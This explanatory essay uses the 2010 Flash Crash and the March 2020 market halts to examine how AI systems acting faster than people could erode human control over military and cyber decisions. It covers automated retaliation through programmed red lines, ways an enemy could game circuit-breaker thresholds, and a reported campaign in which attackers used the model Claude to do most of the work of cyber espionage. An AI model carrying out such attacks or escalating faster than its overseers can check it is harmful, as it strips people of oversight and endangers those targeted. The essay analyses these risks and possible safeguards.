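On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and then mostly recovered within about half an hour. Computers did much of the trading, and the fall in the main futures market ended after an automatic five-second pause. The crash is a well-measured case of machine tempo, a pace of action and reaction that automated systems set and people cannot follow step by step. Several writers on AI fear that rival military systems could react to one another in the same way, with far worse results.

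### Thirteen minutes on May 6, 2010

The American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, traced the crash to one large seller. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' report at length and adds an analysis of every trade in the futures market. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with the market already unsettled, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The company used a program designed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Heavier trading therefore made the program sell faster, even if other traders were only passing the same contracts back and forth.

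The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They and other short-term middlemen in the market together never held more than 6,000 contracts. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market. By about 2:45 the program had sold some 35,000 contracts, or more than 40 a second. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

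At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Its designers meant it to act when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise move the price by more than six index points, or about half a percent. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its earlier level.

The pause did not cover individual shares, which trade on other exchanges. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels, and some shares sold for a penny.

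The 2010 crash did not require a malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law says the regulators found that these traders' algorithms were the "primary drivers" of the crash, but the regulators' own account begins with the mutual fund's sale. The NORAD alarms of June 1980 probably came from a faulty chip, which engineers could replace. The problem in 2010 was how working programs reacted to one another, and testing each program alone might not have revealed it.

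The individual trades were too fast for people to follow, but the crash as a whole was slow enough for someone to intervene. Thirteen minutes is longer than most published estimates of an American president's decision window, and someone at the mutual fund company could have stopped the program if they had understood what it was doing.

### Why five seconds were enough

During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. It then held an auction to set a new starting price, as it does at the start of each trading day. Buyers could therefore bid without worrying that the price would drop again a moment later. Five seconds is long enough for slower computer systems to catch up and for a person already watching the screen to place an order, but too short for a meeting.

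The exchange paused trading for everyone in the E-mini market at once, so no trader fell behind a competitor by waiting, and five seconds without trading did each of them little harm. Low prices also attract buyers, so once the selling paused, some traders had a reason to buy, which would raise the price again.

The timing makes it likely that the pause helped, though one crash can't prove that prices would have kept falling without it. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

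### The automatic halts of March 2020

Stock exchanges already had "circuit breakers" in 2010, introduced after the crash of October 1987. A 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index before 2:30 p.m. would have stopped all share trading, but the big sale began at 2:32, and the index was down only about 9 percent at its lowest.

The exchanges then changed the rules, as the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) explains. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now stops share trading for 15 minutes. A 13 percent fall stops it for another 15, and a 20 percent fall stops it for the rest of the day. The first two halts apply only to falls before 3:25 p.m. Separate limits restrict how fast a single share's price can move.

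The 7 percent halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Each time, the exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. On March 16 they did so one second after the market opened, faster than any person could have reacted.

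Futures trading stopped more slowly because it depended on people. The CME did not receive the automatic signal, so its staff waited for an announcement on a conference call and then stopped trading by hand. This took about a minute, although the call had begun before the halt and everyone on it knew a halt was likely. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

The S&P 500 fell further after all four halts during the pandemic, whereas prices had recovered after the pause in 2010. This is probably because the pandemic was a real reason to sell, and many investors still wanted to after 15 minutes of thought. A pause gives people time to find out whether there is a good reason to sell, but they may still sell if there is one.

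The Working Group found that prices varied less from second to second after trading resumed, and concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. This evidence is suggestive, but there was no equally bad day without a halt for comparison, and the group consisted of exchanges and trading firms judging their own system. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, reaches a similar conclusion, but it also comes from within the industry.

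Critics worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it and so cause it. In 2016 an advisory subcommittee cited some evidence of this in China. After the first American halt, in 1997, prices resumed falling and reached the next threshold within 24 minutes. Many in the industry thought setting the thresholds so close together might have added to the selling.

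The Working Group found no magnet effect in 2020, noting that prices had settled between the 7 and 13 percent thresholds. That is a weak test because it shows little about how traders behaved as the index's fall approached 7 percent.

### How competition could remove people from decisions

Rival armed forces may feel the same pressure for speed as rival traders. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how this pressure could build. One side uses AI to process more information and act sooner. The other side's officers cannot keep up, so they adopt AI too, which makes the fighting even faster. Eventually people can no longer assess the battlefield and have to leave the decisions to machines.

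In *Hyperwar*, Scharre quotes Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's Army Command College, who calls this point a "singularity". Scharre led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons. In a December 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he repeated former deputy defense secretary Robert Work's question about how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

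People could lose control of these decisions without any government choosing to remove them. Officers could keep the power to approve each action and still end up approving everything, because the fight would leave too little time to check.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly argues that a race between the United States and China to build AI far more capable than people would speed up military automation and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. Leaders who did not understand the systems' limits might rely on them too much, especially when facing "huge streams of AI-generated data" under time pressure.

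Automatic retaliation would make the danger worse. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders try to look tough in negotiations by programming "red lines" into their drones. When one side crosses a line, the other side's automatic response crosses another, and the fighting spreads. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this kind of feedback to the 2010 crash. These cases are imagined, but the mechanism is plausible because the crash showed that automated systems can drive one another to an extreme that none of their owners wanted.

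The best evidence of speed comes from a cyber operation described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), in which attackers used the company's AI model, Claude, to spy on other organizations. According to Anthropic, the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. At two requests a second, it would make 600 requests while a person spent five minutes on one decision, unless the system waited.

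Ordinary programs could already send requests that fast. The campaign was new in how much of it the AI carried out between human decisions. But Anthropic does not describe a rival AI reacting to Claude, so this is evidence about only one side of a contest. The attackers also chose when to involve people, so the small number of human decisions doesn't show that competition had forced them to leave people out.

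There is less evidence from the battlefield. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that navies have had missile defenses with an automatic mode since at least the 1980s but have rarely used that mode. Most drones in Ukraine were still remotely controlled and did not coordinate with one another. He thought it might be several decades before war moved too fast for people to handle. AI has advanced quickly, so this may happen sooner, though armed forces often take years to change how they fight.

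Horowitz and colleagues write that automation could speed up conventional fighting and leave less time for careful thought, which may help countries avoid nuclear war. Automation could also give them more time, for instance by making military communications harder to disrupt.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A nuclear attack can't arrive faster than a missile can fly. Even a missile from a nearby submarine takes several minutes, and better computers won't change that. A software attack has no such limit. However, a fast attack doesn't always need a fast response, because the time available depends on how much damage builds up during the wait. A government that discovers that its files were stolen can take weeks to decide what to do, but one whose power grid is failing can't.

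Leaders also face only one question in nuclear warning, and they face it very rarely. NORAD's officers held about seven routine conferences a day in 1979 and early 1980. An AI system taking two actions a second would take that many actions in under four seconds, too fast for anyone to hold a conference about each one.

One advantage of such frequent decisions is that people can measure how often the system is wrong and improve it. Shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt in March 2020, and the Working Group thought practice from the first three was one possible reason. Nuclear officers have never had practice with a real attack. But when decisions are frequent, the most dangerous one may look much like the routine ones, and an officer who has approved thousands of harmless actions could easily approve it too.

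The most important difference is that rival states have no common operator. An exchange can stop all its traders without asking them. Even the American stock and futures markets, which have different operators, needed shared rules and an open phone line to stop together. In Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre pointed out that battlefields lack the market's circuit breakers, and in 2025 he still saw no way to call a "timeout" in war. Anthropic could disrupt the spying campaign partly because the attackers were using its model, but a state running its own model would have no such company to stop it.

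The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a military version of the circuit breaker. Each AI system would automatically restrict its actions once fighting passed a set intensity, giving commanders time to assess the situation. A state that adopted this alone would slow its own forces but not the enemy's. An enemy who knew the threshold could stay just below it, or strike as hard as possible before the limits took effect, much as traders might rush to sell before a halt. Two states could agree to adopt the limits together, but neither could easily check that the other's software would obey them.

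A pause might not end the fighting even if both sides observed it. In a market, low prices bring in buyers, but nothing similar makes a damaged army want peace.

### Whether the nuclear safeguards would work

**Independent evidence** helped American officers dismiss the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. In an AI contest, commanders would need event records that had not passed through the system recommending action. They would also need a way to check the system against those records quickly, which probably means a second automated system. Real independence is harder to achieve than it looks. The market halts of 2020 relied on one company's calculation of the S&P 500. The calculation reached the exchanges' data system through three feeds, but an error in it would have appeared in all three, and the Working Group recommended a second calculation by a separate organization. A military would also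 face an enemy trying to corrupt its evidence. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

**Reversible first steps** would mean letting AI act alone only when people could undo the result. It could disconnect a computer from a network, for example, but not attack the suspected source of an intrusion. Markets can reverse some mistakes, and in March 2020 options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts. But nobody can undo the theft of a secret or the death of a ship's crew. Even a step that one side can reverse may provoke the other. Starting bomber engines in June 1980 did little harm partly because people on the other side had time to wait rather than respond. An automated opponent might respond before anyone could reverse the step.

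**Forces that survive waiting** reduce the pressure to act on uncertain evidence. For computer networks, the equivalent would be backup systems that an attacker could not reach, so a government could still function without its main network. This may be the most useful of the four safeguards, because a state can build it without the enemy's agreement. It would fail where a fraction of a second decides who survives. A ship about to be hit, for example, loses far more by waiting than a country with submarines at sea. Scharre expects some kinds of combat to be decided that quickly.

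AI might weaken this safeguard in the nuclear case too. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such methods. But a government that believed its forces were exposed might fire sooner in a crisis, even if that belief was wrong.

**Authority to say no** would require the system to wait while a person checked the evidence, and to proceed only if that person approved the next step. Some orders are also hard to turn into rules for a machine. Scharre gives the example of telling soldiers that they may defend themselves but must not start a war. People can usually make sense of this, but he doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences of their actions as well as people do. Yet if waiting risks defeat, commanders will be tempted to approve actions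 in batches or let the system continue by default. The person could still refuse, but would seldom have enough time to judge when to do so.

When systems act faster than people can, people may have to use that authority in advance, by deciding what will make a system stop. The stock exchanges did this before March 2020, and their automatic stops worked faster than the phone call to the CME. Programmed red lines are also decisions made in advance, but they commit a system to attack. A false alarm that triggers an automatic stop loses the owner some time and perhaps some ground, while one that triggers an automatic attack gives the enemy's system a real attack to respond to.
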